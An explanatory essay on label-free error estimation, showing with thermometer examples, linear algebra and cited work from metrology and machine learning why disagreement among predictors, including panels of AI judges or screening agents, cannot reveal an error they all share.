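# Why label-free error estimation cannot detect a bias that all predictors share

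## Estimating errors without the right answers

Label-free error estimation means estimating how wrong several predictors are from their outputs alone. A predictor is anything that returns an estimate for each item, such as a weather model, a laboratory instrument, a program that makes maps from photographs, an opinion poll, or an AI system that grades essays. The correct values are called the ground truth, and an item is labelled if someone has supplied its correct value. A predictor's error on a labelled item is the difference between its estimate and the correct value. When no items are labelled, label-free methods use disagreement between predictors, because two predictors that return different values for the same item cannot both be right.

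We can use disagreement among predictors to learn a lot about their errors, but not to detect a bias they all share. If every predictor is off by the same amount, they disagree exactly as much as they would if none were off.

People accept this limit because labels are often hard to get. Eyre and Madras (2025) say in *Regression for the Mean* that much work on model evaluation assumes sizeable labelled samples, which are resource-intensive to obtain. Labels can also come too late, as when someone must act on a forecast today. In other cases, nobody can get them. Gray and Allan (1974) point out in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* that in practice the only way to measure an atomic clock's stability is to compare it with other clocks, which have instabilities of their own. O'Bryon (1977), in *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability*,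 a report for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, raises the difficulty that nobody can repeat a test that destroys the object being tested. O'Bryon's remedy is to have several instruments measure the same event at once.

### Three thermometers

Suppose three cheap thermometers hang side by side on an outside wall, and nobody owns a better one to check them against. On four mornings they give these readings in degrees Celsius:

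| Morning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

A and B differ by −1, 3, −3 and 1 degrees. Their disagreement is the mean squared difference, which is 5. The same calculation gives 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C.

If the three thermometers err independently and none reads higher than the others on average, the disagreement of each pair is the sum of their scatters. The second assumption can be checked from the column averages, which are all 17.5. The three pairs give three equations in three unknowns, and the solution is 1 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C (1 + 4 = 5, 1 + 9 = 10, 4 + 9 = 13). This shows, without a reference, that A is the steadiest thermometer and C the least steady.

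The true temperatures may have been 15, 18, 20 and 17. In that case A was off by +1, +1, −1 and −1, which averages to zero. But the wall may instead catch the morning sun and warm all three thermometers by two degrees, so that the true temperatures were 13, 16, 18 and 15. Then A was off by +3, +3, +1 and +1. Both cases produce exactly the table above, and therefore the same disagreements and the same answer of 1, 4 and 9.

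Four standard terms describe how the two stories differ. An *error* is the reading minus the true value. The *bias* of a thermometer is the average of its errors, which for A is zero in the first story and two degrees in the second. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, which for A is 1 in both. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the square of the bias plus the variance. For A it is 1 in the shade and 2² + 1 = 5 in the sun. For B it rises from 4 to 8, and for C from 9 to 13. We could calculate the variances from the disagreements between the thermometers, but not the mean squared errors.

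### How the true value cancels

Write y(x) for the true value of item x and f_i(x) for the output of predictor i. Then

f_i(x) = y(x) + δ_i(x),

where δ_i(x) is the error of predictor i on that item. This looks like mere bookkeeping, but Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge (2019), in *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors*, call it a postulate, and rightly, since it requires y(x) to be the same for every predictor. Their example of a violation is a set of predictors that made their estimates at different times while the quantity itself was changing. A thermometer that someone reads at dawn and another that someone reads at noon have no common y(x).

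Where the postulate holds, subtracting one predictor's output from another's gives

f_i(x) − f_j(x) = δ_i(x) − δ_j(x).

The true value has canceled, so we can compute the left side without it, and the right side contains only errors. The same subtraction works for group averages. In *Autonomous Geometric Precision Error Estimation in Low-Level Computer Vision Tasks*, Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz (2008) subtract the average of one group of height maps made from aerial photographs from the average of another. The true height at each point cancels because it enters both averages with a total weight of one.

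There are two useful things to do with the difference. Averaging it over all items gives the relative bias of the two predictors, μ_i − μ_j. Squaring it first and then averaging gives the disagreement,

D_ij = M_ii − 2M_ij + M_jj,

where M_ij is the average of δ_i(x)δ_j(x) over the items. The middle term measures how far the two predictors err together, and dropping it is what the independence assumption amounted to for the thermometers.

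| Symbol | Meaning | Computable from the outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| f_i(x) | output of predictor i on item x | yes |
| y(x) | ground truth for item x | no |
| δ_i(x) | error of predictor i on item x | no |
| μ_i, σ_i² | mean (bias) and variance of δ_i | no |
| M_ij | average of δ_iδ_j; M_ii is the mean squared error of predictor i | no |
| μ_i − μ_j | relative bias | yes |
| D_ij | disagreement | yes |
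| b | shared bias: a constant error that all the predictors have in common | no |
| v | variance of an error that is the same for all predictors on each item but changes from item to item | no |

The last column uses the distinction in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) between *observable statistics*, which require no knowledge of the correct values, and *ground truth statistics*, which do. Label-free estimation tries to infer the second kind from the first by adding assumptions, and a "no" in the table means only that the outputs alone do not determine the answer. Label-free estimation yields only summary facts about the errors, not the true temperature on any given morning. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare it to the Good–Turing method in ecology, which estimates how many species a survey missed from how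 many it recorded once, twice and so on, without identifying the missing species.

The subtraction is simple enough that several fields developed it separately. The statistician Frank Grubbs published a version for measuring instruments in 1948. O'Bryon restates it as writing two instruments' readings in adjacent columns and subtracting one from the other, which removes the true value. Gray and Allan used three-way comparisons for clocks at the US National Bureau of Standards. *The N-Cornered Hat method for Estimating Error Variances between Multiple Data Sets* (Sjoberg, Anthes and Rieckh, 2019) describes how Gray and Allan's approach, called the "three-cornered hat", later spread to sea-surface winds and temperatures, rainfall and soil moisture. Researchers in another field independently developed a similar three-way method.

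In machine learning, this line of work starts with Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the error rates of observers classifying the same cases. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) still conceded that estimating a predictor's error with no labels "may seem surprising". Their method requires knowing how the correct answers are distributed overall. *Crowdsourcing Regression* (Tenzer, Dror and colleagues, 2022) starts with only the experts' predictions on unlabelled data.

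### Precision, trueness and accuracy

The thermometers on the sunny wall are off in two different ways. Everyday English has no settled words for the difference, but metrology, the science of measurement, does. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of standard 5725 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

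*Precision* is how closely independent results agree with one another under stated conditions. It depends only on random error and, in the standard's words, "does not relate to the true value". *Trueness* is how close the long-run average result comes to the true value, and bias is the usual measure of it. *Accuracy* is how close a result comes to the true value, so it depends on both precision and trueness. On the sunny wall, A is the most precise of the three thermometers. It is also the most accurate, but only because all three have the same two-degree bias.

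Many writers use "accuracy" to mean trueness alone. According to ISO, this was once the standard meaning, until it became clear that many people took the word to cover random as well as systematic effects. The term "trueness" was invented later, partly because doctors and lawyers had philosophical objections to the word "bias". The older usage persists in the literature on label-free estimation. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, for example, use the zeroing screw on a precision scale to illustrate how cheap accuracy is. They mean trueness, because turning the screw removes a constant offset but does not reduce scatter. In machine learning, accuracy has yet another meaning, the share of items a classifier gets right.

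When many laboratories apply the same method to identical samples, the ISO standard distinguishes two kinds of bias. It measures the *laboratory component of bias* from the overall average of the laboratories, and the *bias of the measurement method* from an accepted reference value. The laboratories can estimate the first by comparing their results, but they need the reference value to detect the method's bias because they all share it.

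The standard allows the reference to be a value from scientific theory, a certified value from a national or international organisation, or a consensus value from collaborative experiments. If none of these exists, the reference is the mean of a specified population of measurements. A bias common to the whole population is then calculated as zero, however large it really is, because the mean includes it.

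### A geometric definition

A single average error can't fully describe bias in maps and three-dimensional models. A model of a landscape can be too far north, tilted, or the wrong size, and each is a single fault that affects every point. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz therefore define precision and accuracy by how much of the error a single correction could remove.

Take several models of the same scene. The total error is the squared distance between each modelled point and its true position, summed over all points and all models:

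total error = Σ_models Σ_points [x_model − x_true]²

Now apply one global transformation T, such as a shift, to all the models together, and choose the T that makes the sum as small as possible:

precision error = min_T Σ_models Σ_points [T(x_model) − x_true]²

The accuracy error is the difference between the two. (Finding the best T takes the true positions, so this defines the quantities without yet offering a way to estimate them.)

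Their two examples each contain only one kind of error. A reconstruction that is perfect except that every location lies one metre too far north has an accuracy error of one metre and no precision error, because a single shift south corrects it. A perfect reconstruction with zero-mean random noise added separately to each height has only precision error, because some points are then too high and others too low, and no single shift can correct both.

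The same T applies to every model, so it cannot correct each model's bias separately. Suppose one map sits a metre too far north and another a metre too far south. A shift that corrects the first makes the second worse, and the best single shift is zero. Both maps are biased, yet the definition counts all of their error as precision error. When the predictions are ordinary numbers and only constant shifts are allowed, the best shift subtracts the average of all the predictors' biases. The accuracy error, per predictor and item, is the square of that average. The precision error is the remainder, which is the average variance plus the spread of the individual biases around their mean. For the thermometers in the sun, the accuracy error is 2² = 4 and the precision error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7.

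The line between accuracy and precision depends on which transformations T may include. A technical report from the same year, *Autonomous estimates of horizontal decorrelation lengths for digital elevation models* (Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz, 2008), discusses a garden column that other researchers had reconstructed from a sequence of photographs. Lengths in the model were wrong by a factor of 40.5, but the factor was nearly the same everywhere, with a standard deviation of 5.4%. If T may rescale the model, one correction removes almost all of the error, so the column is very inaccurate but fairly precise. If T may only shift and rotate the model, the error in size remains in the minimum, and the same column is very imprecise.

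Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz find that shifting their height maps together in any direction, or rotating them together about a vertical axis, leaves the averaged differences between the maps unchanged. Other rotations move heights to different grid positions, so they conclude that the method suits a camera that measures the vertical direction very accurately. They also warn against equating their terms "accuracy" and "precision" with bias and variance, because the error covariances they estimate do not generally split into an accuracy part plus a precision part.

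Suppose each thermometer also reads ten per cent too high, on top of its own random errors, so that f_i(x) = 1.1y(x) + δ_i(x), where δ_i(x) is now the random part alone. The common error is 1.6 degrees on a morning of 16 degrees and 2 degrees on a morning of 20. No constant shift removes it entirely, so if T can only shift the readings, part of it counts as precision error. But f_i(x) − f_j(x) is still δ_i(x) − δ_j(x), because the common error cancels along with the true temperature even though it is not constant. Disagreement therefore omits any error that all the predictors share on an item, including the part that this definition counts as precision error.

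## Proof that a shared bias leaves no trace in disagreement

Three predictors have three unknown biases, μ_1, μ_2 and μ_3. Averaging the differences between their outputs gives three equations, with numbers on the right that anyone can compute without labels:

μ_1 − μ_2 = d_12

μ_1 − μ_3 = d_13

μ_2 − μ_3 = d_23

These three equations do not determine the three unknowns, because the third equation is the second minus the first. Anyone who knows d_12 and d_13 can calculate d_23, so measuring it adds no information.

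The coefficients on the left form a matrix with the rows (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The *rank* of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the rest. Here it is 2, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note in their 2019 paper. Since there are three unknowns, there is one independent way to change them without changing anything on the right. The set of all such changes is the *null space*. If the biases change by c_1, c_2 and c_3, the differences stay the same only if c_1 − c_2 = 0 and c_1 − c_3 = 0, so all three changes must be equal. The null space therefore consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), which add the same amount to every bias.

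A quantity is *identifiable* if the observable data determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Relative biases are identifiable from the predictors' outputs, but a shared bias is not.

This also means that when predictors differ on average, their outputs show that at least one is biased but not which. Suppose thermometers B and C both read two degrees higher than A on average. A may be right and the other two high, B and C may be right and A low, or A may be ten degrees too high and the others twelve. The outputs fit all three cases equally well. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues consider this ambiguity a worse problem than the unknown common offset, which they regard as easy to fix.

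Adding more predictors does not make a shared bias detectable. Comparing the first of n predictors with each of the others gives n − 1 independent equations, and every remaining difference follows from two of these. The rank is therefore n − 1, the number of unknowns is n, and the null space still consists of the multiples of (1, 1, …, 1). A hundredth predictor adds 99 comparisons but only one independent equation, and it also adds one unknown bias.

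Metrologists know this problem well. Cameron (1974), in *The Use of the Method of Least Squares in Calibration*, a US National Bureau of Standards report, gives an example with gauge blocks, which are metal blocks used as length standards. The laboratory measures only the difference in length between two blocks. Four blocks A, B, C and D give six pairs, and the method of least squares turns the six measurements into four equations. The first is 3A − B − C − D = y_1 + y_2 + y_3, where the y's are the measured differences between A and the other blocks. The other three equations have the same pattern, and the left sides of all four add up to zero, so there is no unique solution. Cameron's remedy is a "restraint", such as a known length for one block or a known total for all four, which further comparisons among the blocks cannot supply.

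In their 2008 technical report, Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz subtract each height map from the average of all the maps. This gives n equations for the n biases, and they call the system "well-determined". But the n equations add up to zero, so one is redundant. Raising every map by a metre changes none of them. The system has a unique solution only under the further condition that the biases average to zero, and that solution gives each map's bias relative to the collection. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz add that the calculated bias depends on which maps are in the collection and is not a property of the map itself.

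### Squared errors

Disagreement uses squared differences, which involve more unknowns. For two predictors it is, as before,

D_ij = M_ii + M_jj − 2M_ij.

Each pair of predictors gives one such equation, which makes n(n − 1)/2 equations. The unknowns are the n mean squared errors M_ii and one average product M_ij for each pair, which makes n(n + 1)/2 unknowns. So there are always n more unknowns than equations.

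| Predictors | Equations | Unknowns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 100 |

Each M_ij with i ≠ j appears in only one equation, so none of the equations is redundant this time, and the shortfall is exactly n.

One might hope to find the missing equations in more complicated comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz compare averages of whole groups of maps, and in their ICML paper they put the number of ways to do this with ten maps at around fifty thousand. Only 45 of the resulting equations are independent, the same number as there are pairs. The reason is that the mean square of any such difference is already a weighted sum of the pairwise disagreements. For example, the mean squared difference between the average of A and B, on one side, and C, on the other, equals

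½D_AC + ½D_BC − ¼D_AB.

With the thermometers' disagreements of 10, 13 and 5, this is 10.25, and nobody needs to go back to the readings to find it.

Vogel and Ménard (2023), in *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed*, find the same shortfall for weather and climate data, although they work with data that have a mean of zero, so their unknowns are variances and covariances and don't include bias. Each new overlapping dataset requires forecasters to make one more assumption about errors, but the number of error statistics they can estimate grows with the square of the number of datasets.

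Adding predictors shrinks the shortfall as a proportion of the equations needed, but this does not help detect a shared bias, which remains in the null space for any n. Ten predictors supply 82% of the equations they need and a hundred supply 98%. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz emphasize this increase because it means relatively few of the error products have to be zero for the problem to become solvable.

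The technical report wrongly gives n(n − 1)/2 unknowns and a rank of n(n − 1)/2 − n. The shortfall of n is correct, but both totals are too small by n, apparently because the formula for the unknowns counts the pairs and omits the n mean squared errors. For three predictors, the report's formula gives a rank of zero, but three thermometers give three usable equations. The ICML paper has the correct figures, as does the 2020 paper on independence tests by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues.

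### Which errors fit the same disagreements

The null space for squared errors has a simple description. Choose any n numbers a_1, …, a_n, and replace every M_ij by

M_ij + a_i + a_j.

For a mean squared error, where i = j, this adds 2a_i. The right side of the equation for D_ij then changes by 2a_i + 2a_j − 2(a_i + a_j), which is zero. So the new errors fit the observed disagreements as well as the old ones did.

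No other changes have this property. If adding N_ij to each M_ij leaves every disagreement unchanged, then N_ii + N_jj = 2N_ij for every pair. Setting a_i = N_ii/2 gives N_ij = a_i + a_j, which is the form above. This form has n free numbers, which accounts for the whole shortfall.

A constant shift is one case. If every predictor's error increases by b, the average of (δ_i + b)(δ_j + b) is

M_ij + bμ_i + bμ_j + b²,

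so a_i = bμ_i + b²/2. When the predictors have no bias to begin with, every a_i is b²/2, and every entry M_ij rises by b².

The shift has to be the same for every predictor. The 2020 paper loosely describes its equation for D_ij as invariant to arbitrary shifts "for each regressor" (a regressor is a predictor that returns a number). Read literally, this allows a different shift for each predictor, which would make the claim false. Suppose we add three degrees to all of thermometer A's readings and leave B and C alone. The disagreement between A and B rises from 5 to 14, and between A and C from 10 to 19. Solving the three equations as before now gives 10 for A, which is its variance of 1 plus the square of the added bias. B and C keep their values of 4 and 9. So the equation does detect a bias that one predictor has and the others lack, provided that the others are unbiased.

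Separate shifts leave D_ij unchanged only if one first subtracts each predictor's average from its outputs. This subtraction leaves only the scatter in D_ij, which otherwise also includes the squared relative bias (μ_i − μ_j)². The 2020 paper treats the two procedures as equivalent, although they measure different quantities. Neither version of D_ij contains the shared bias.

Psychologists face a related problem when they study people's judgments. In Thurstonian models, a person comparing two things has a hidden impression of each, and the answer depends only on the difference between those impressions. Tsai shows that, without further constraints, such comparisons can narrow the variances and covariances of the impressions to a class of equivalent solutions but cannot identify which solution in the class is correct.

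### A worked example

Suppose the three thermometers, with their independent scatter of 1, 4 and 9, all read five degrees too high. Their pairwise disagreements are still 5, 10 and 13.

To solve for the errors, the label-free method sets the three average products M_AB, M_AC and M_BC to zero. Adding A's disagreements with B and C and subtracting the disagreement between B and C then gives 2M_AA = 5 + 10 − 13 = 2, so M_AA is 1. The same calculation for B and C gives M_BB = 4 and M_CC = 9. The estimated typical errors are the square roots of these values, which are 1, 2 and 3 degrees.

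| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, as solved | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Root mean squared error, as solved | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| True mean squared error | 26 | 29 | 34 |
| True root mean squared error | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The mistake is setting the products to zero. Even with perfectly independent scatter, each product is 5² = 25, because every thermometer reads 5 degrees too high. The method requires both independent scatter and no bias, and the second condition is easy to overlook when the assumption is described only as "independent".

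The estimates rank the thermometers correctly, because the same 25 is missing from each mean squared error, but they exaggerate the gaps between typical errors. C looks three times as bad as A, when its typical error is really only 14% larger. Nothing in the readings limits how wrong the estimates can be. With a shared bias of 50 degrees, the disagreements would still be 5, 10 and 13, and the solution would still be 1, 2 and 3.

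### Moving the truth instead of the predictors

So far the argument has dealt with averages and mean squares, and a cleverer statistic might seem to do better. It can't, for a reason that needs no matrices. Take any function s(x) of the items and write

f_i(x) = y(x) + δ_i(x) = [y(x) − s(x)] + [δ_i(x) + s(x)].

On the first account, the truth is y(x) and the errors are δ_i(x). On the second, the truth is y(x) − s(x), and every predictor's error is larger by s(x). The outputs f_i(x) are exactly the same on both accounts for every item. A label-free statistic uses only these outputs, so it has the same value on both accounts. This holds for higher powers of the differences, patterns over time and anything a neural network could learn from the predictions, even with an unlimited number of items.

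The argument fails only if an assumption about the truth or about the errors rules out one of the two accounts. For instance, if the average of the true temperatures is known, a shift that changes this average is ruled out. Assuming that the errors are independent rules out some choices of s(x), but not a constant one, because adding a constant does not make anyone's scatter depend on anyone else's.

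The function s(x) need not be constant, as in the earlier example of an error of ten per cent of the temperature. The wall might also be warm on sunny mornings and cold on windy ones, so that all the thermometers read too high on some days and too low on others. Suppose this shared error averages zero, has variance v and is unrelated to the thermometers' individual errors. Then every M_ij rises by v, so each thermometer's mean squared error is larger by v, although no thermometer has gained a bias and the disagreements are unchanged.

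If the shared error may also be related to the individual errors, even the ranking is in doubt. Thermometer C read 18, 15, 17 and 20 degrees on the four mornings, and the label-free solution made it the least steady of the three. But if those were the true temperatures, C was perfect. A was then off by −2, 4, 2 and −4 degrees, with a mean squared error of 10, and B was off by −1, 1, 5 and −5, with a mean squared error of 13. The disagreements are still 10, 13 and 5, as observed, and all three thermometers are right on average. In this account A and B err together (the average product of their errors is 9), so assuming independent errors would rule it out, but the readings alone can't. The outputs of any predictor in any collection can be treated as the truth in the same way without contradicting the data.

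The outputs of one predictor on N items are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. The disagreement D_ij is the squared distance between the points for predictors i and j, divided by N. The ground truth is another point in the same space, and M_ii is its squared distance from predictor i's point, also divided by N. The outputs determine the positions of the predictors' points, but the truth could be anywhere. A shared bias moves the truth relative to the predictors' points along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a shared error that varies by item moves it in some other direction.

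In this picture, setting M_ij to zero means assuming that the lines from the truth to predictors i and j meet at a right angle. For the thermometers, 1 + 4 = 5 is then Pythagoras' theorem. The right angles determine how far the truth is from the predictors, which could otherwise be any distance.

There is one thing that the distances do establish without any assumption beyond a common truth. Wherever the truth lies, the distance from one predictor to another cannot be longer than the route that goes through the truth, so

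√D_ij ≤ √M_ii + √M_jj.

For B and C the left side is √13, or about 3.6 degrees, so at least one of them must have a root mean squared error of 1.8 degrees or more. Large disagreement therefore proves that some predictor is far off. No similar inequality limits the errors from above, so predictors that agree closely can all be far off.

### Why requiring possible variances is not enough

Some choices of the numbers a_i are impossible because they would give a predictor a negative mean squared error, or give two predictors a correlation outside the range from −1 to 1. Ruling these out might leave only one choice.

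Tavella and Premoli, in *Characterization of Frequency Standard Instability by Estimation of Their Covariance Matrix*, examine this for three atomic clocks. They drop the usual assumption that the clocks err independently, which leaves three equations in six unknowns. They take the third clock as a reference and write every solution in terms of three free numbers: the reference clock's variance, r_33, and its covariances with the other two clocks, r_13 and r_23. These three numbers and the measured differences determine the other two variances and the remaining covariance.

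The matrix of variances and covariances must be *positive definite*, meaning that every weighted combination of the clocks' errors (with weights that are not all zero) has a positive variance. Tavella and Premoli find that, for a given r_33, the acceptable pairs of r_13 and r_23 fill the inside of an ellipse, which grows as r_33 grows. They conclude that many positive definite matrices fit the same measurements, so they add a criterion that favours low correlation between clocks.

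At the center of the ellipse, r_13 and r_23 both equal r_33, which means that each of the other two clocks has all of the reference clock's error plus some error of its own. All three clocks therefore share the reference clock's error, which has variance r_33. The center passes the test for every positive r_33, so the mathematical rules for variances exclude some solutions but set no upper limit on an error that all the clocks share.

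### Shared errors that vary from item to item

AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers are called *judges*, and the same problem arises for each answer they grade. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the disagreement on a single answer as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean score. If all the judges overrate an answer by two points, the panel's mean is also two points too high, so subtracting it from each score removes the error. The shared error is again a multiple of the vector (1, 1, …, 1), with a separate multiple for each answer. The paper concludes that a common error that varies by answer cannot be identified from the scores and their disagreement without an external anchor or an added assumption about how the judges err.

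Nobody can tell from the outputs alone how much of a shared error is constant in practice, so it has to be measured. *Wrong Together* (2026) measured this for AI models that simulate users answering surveys. Across the simulators, 58% of the error variance was shared, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. About 38% of all the error variance was therefore shared and constant, and another 20% was shared but differed between countries. Subtracting a single constant would have left that 20% in place. These figures cover one task and may well be different for thermometers or maps, but they show that a shared error can vary in practice.

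### Yes-or-no answers

When predictors sort items into two classes, we can't add a constant to the truth, but we can still change it without changing the outputs. The simplest way is to replace every true label with its opposite. A classifier that was right on 90% of the items is then right on 10%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that this ambiguity remains even when the classifiers' errors are independent, because the equations have two solutions, with accuracies of x in one and 1 − x in the other. They choose between the two by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance.

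Without independence, there are far more than two possibilities. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider a group of AI agents that decide which items to pass to a human assessor. An item is relevant if the assessor would accept it. Because the agents are built on similar models, they may all work from the same incomplete representation of each item. Chang and Zhang call this representation Z and assume that relevance can affect the agents' outputs only through Z.

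Let η(z) be the share of relevant items among those with picture z. The distribution of the agents' outputs depends on how common each picture is and how the agents respond to it, but not on η. We can therefore change η, and with it the correct answers, in any way without affecting the outputs. Let g(z) be the probability that the agents' combined decision is to pass an item with picture z. Chang and Zhang prove that, as η varies, the accuracy of that decision takes every value from the average of min{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)} to the average of max{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)}. If the picture fully determines the decision, g is always 0 or 1, and the accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%. A unanimous group may therefore be right every time or wrong every time, and no statistic of its outputs can distinguish the two cases.

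Adding agents of the same kind doesn't remove the errors. If 70% of the items with a certain picture are relevant, any rule that uses only the picture is wrong on at least 30% of them, however many agents it combines. Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of the 1,000 papers submitted to an imaginary conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The nominations alone would be equally consistent with the experts accepting all 200 or none, unless the reviewers' errors are independent within the acceptable papers and within the unacceptable ones.

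The same difficulty affects methods based on Dawid and Skene's work on observers who classify the same cases. Under suitable conditions, these methods recover each observer's error rate relative to a hidden category that explains why the observers agree. Chang and Zhang note that one cannot tell from the outputs whether the hidden category is the truth. It may instead be a mistaken classification that the observers share, in which case the method measures how closely each observer follows it.

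## What assuming independence or sparse errors can and cannot repair

The system for the squared errors always has n fewer equations than unknowns, so solving it requires added assumptions. The usual assumption, as with the thermometers, is that the predictors are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, which makes every M_ij with i ≠ j zero.

### Three predictors with independent errors

Under this assumption, the solution for predictor 1 is

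M_11 = (D_12 + D_13 − D_23)/2,

and swapping the labels gives the other two. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013), which concerns catalogues of radio source positions, also gives a version for n predictors. Add up predictor i's disagreements with all the others, subtract B, and divide by n − 2, where B is the sum of the disagreements over all pairs divided by n − 1.

To see what the formula measures when the assumption is false, we can substitute the full expression for each disagreement. The right side becomes

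M_11 − M_12 − M_13 + M_23,

which is the average of (f_1 − f_2)(f_1 − f_3) over the items.

If the scatter is independent and the predictors share a bias b, the three products all equal b², and the formula gives M_11 − b². If they instead share an error that varies from item to item with variance v and is unrelated to the scatter, the formula gives M_11 − v. In both cases the estimate is too low by exactly the shared part, and the version for n predictors is too low by the same amount for any n.

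An error that only predictors 1 and 2 share also distorts the comparison. M_12 is then v and the other two products are zero, so the estimates for predictors 1 and 2 are too low by v. The estimate for predictor 3 is too high by v, even though predictor 3 does not make the shared error.

### Predictors with different biases

Now let the scatter be independent but give each predictor its own bias μ_i. The average of (f_1 − f_2)(f_1 − f_3) is then

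σ_1² + (μ_1 − μ_2)(μ_1 − μ_3),

so predictor 1's estimate is its variance plus a product of two relative biases. The table shows the result for the three thermometers, with variances of 1, 4 and 9.

| Biases of A, B and C | Estimated mean squared errors | True mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 10, 4, 9 | 10, 4, 9 |
| 0, −3, −3 | 10, 4, 9 | 1, 13, 18 |
| 0, 3, −3 | −8, 22, 27 | 1, 13, 18 |

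When only A is biased, as in an earlier example, the extra term is 3 × 3 = 9 for A and zero for B and C, so all three estimates are right. When B and C are both three degrees low and A is unbiased, the term is again 9 for A and zero for the others, so A appears to be the worst thermometer even though it is by far the most accurate. Each thermometer's bias differs by the same three degrees between the two cases, so the readings can't be used to tell the cases apart.

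In the third row, A's average lies between the other two, and its extra term is 3 × (−3) = −9, so its estimated mean squared error is −8, which is impossible. A negative estimate is therefore a warning that the assumptions are wrong or, with few items, that chance has produced a large error. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* reports that related errors often make the method fail in this way.

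*Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018) shows that if one of the three estimates is negative, the other two must be positive and larger in size, because any two estimates add up to a disagreement, which can't be negative. Small biases are easy to miss because they can distort an estimate without making it negative. With biases of 0, 0.5 and −0.5, A's estimate would be 0.75, a plausible number that makes A look slightly better than it is.

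If we first subtract each predictor's average from its outputs, these extra terms disappear and we get 1, 4 and 9 in every row, but we also lose the information that correctly identified A in the first row.

With more predictors, the formula attributes some of the error from a shared bias to every predictor, including the unbiased ones. If two of five predictors share a bias β and the scatter is independent, the formula for n predictors adds β²/2 to the estimate for each biased predictor and β²/6 to the estimate for each unbiased one. The correct additions are β² and zero. If three of the five share the bias, the formula adds β²/6 for each biased predictor and β²/2 for each unbiased one.

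### Choosing the smallest errors

Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz made two height maps from each pair of photographs, and at first they allowed for correlated errors only between the two maps from the same pair. For ten maps, this leaves 15 unknowns and 45 equations. But a faulty camera or a change in the weather could also cause correlated errors in maps from different photographs, so they looked for a method that doesn't require specifying in advance which maps have correlated errors.

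They found it in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that solves systems with too few equations by assuming that the solution is *sparse*, meaning that most of the unknowns are zero. The ideal choice is the solution with the fewest nonzero entries, but finding it essentially requires checking every possible set of entries, which takes far too long for large systems (Candes and Tao, 2004, *Decoding by Linear Programming*). *ℓ1-minimisation* instead picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For each unknown x, one introduces a number u that must be at least x and at least −x, then minimises the sum of the u's subject to the equations. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and under certain conditions its solution is also the sparsest.

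The method is easiest to follow for average errors. Suppose predictor 1 gives values that are Δ higher on average than those of predictors 2 and 3, which agree. The biases that fit are

(Δ + t, t, t)

for any number t. At t = 0 the absolute values add up to |Δ|. At t = −Δ the biases are (0, −Δ, −Δ), with a sum of 2|Δ|, and every other t also gives more than |Δ|. ℓ1-minimisation therefore blames predictor 1 and clears the others.

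Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues presented this method in 2019 as a way to detect and correct a single biased predictor. They also consider the opposite case, in which predictor 1 is unbiased and the other two both have bias Δ. The absolute values of the true biases (0, Δ, Δ) sum to 2|Δ|, but (−Δ, 0, 0) fits the outputs equally well and its absolute values sum to only |Δ|. The method therefore selects the second solution, which wrongly assigns a bias to predictor 1 and none to the other two.

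For more reassurance, they suggest using five predictors. If the last two share a bias of Δ, the absolute values in the true solution (0, 0, 0, Δ, Δ) sum to 2|Δ|, and those in the alternative (−Δ, −Δ, −Δ, 0, 0) sum to 3|Δ|. The method picks the solution with the smaller sum, which here is the true one. It would pick the wrong one if three of the five shared the bias.

For average errors, ℓ1-minimisation sets the median error to zero, which explains these examples. Choosing t amounts to choosing a value for the true average, and the size of each predictor's bias is the distance from its average output to that value. Raising the value slightly moves it closer to the predictors above it and further from those below, so the sum of the distances falls as long as more than half of the predictors are above. The sum is therefore smallest at the median. When most of the predictors agree, the median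 is their shared value, and the method treats that value as correct. If two of four predictors share one average output and the other two share another, every value in between gives the same sum, so the method doesn't single out one answer.

The median can be correct even when most predictors are biased. If five predictors have biases of −2, 0, 0, 3 and 7, the median is still zero because the nonzero biases fall on both sides of zero. But if all five share the same bias, the solution (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) also fits the outputs, and minimizing the sum of absolute biases selects it because that sum can't be smaller than zero.

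The same thing happens for squared errors, where the unknowns are the M_ij. If the scatter is independent and all the predictors share a bias b, subtracting b² from every M_ij reduces the sum without changing any disagreement. With four or more predictors, the solution with the smallest sum has M_ij = 0 for all i ≠ j, which is the same solution we would get by assuming independence. With three predictors, other solutions tie with it. ℓ1-minimisation can correct for a few strong correlations between particular predictors, as it apparently did for the terrain maps, but a bias common to all of them makes every M_ij nonzero.

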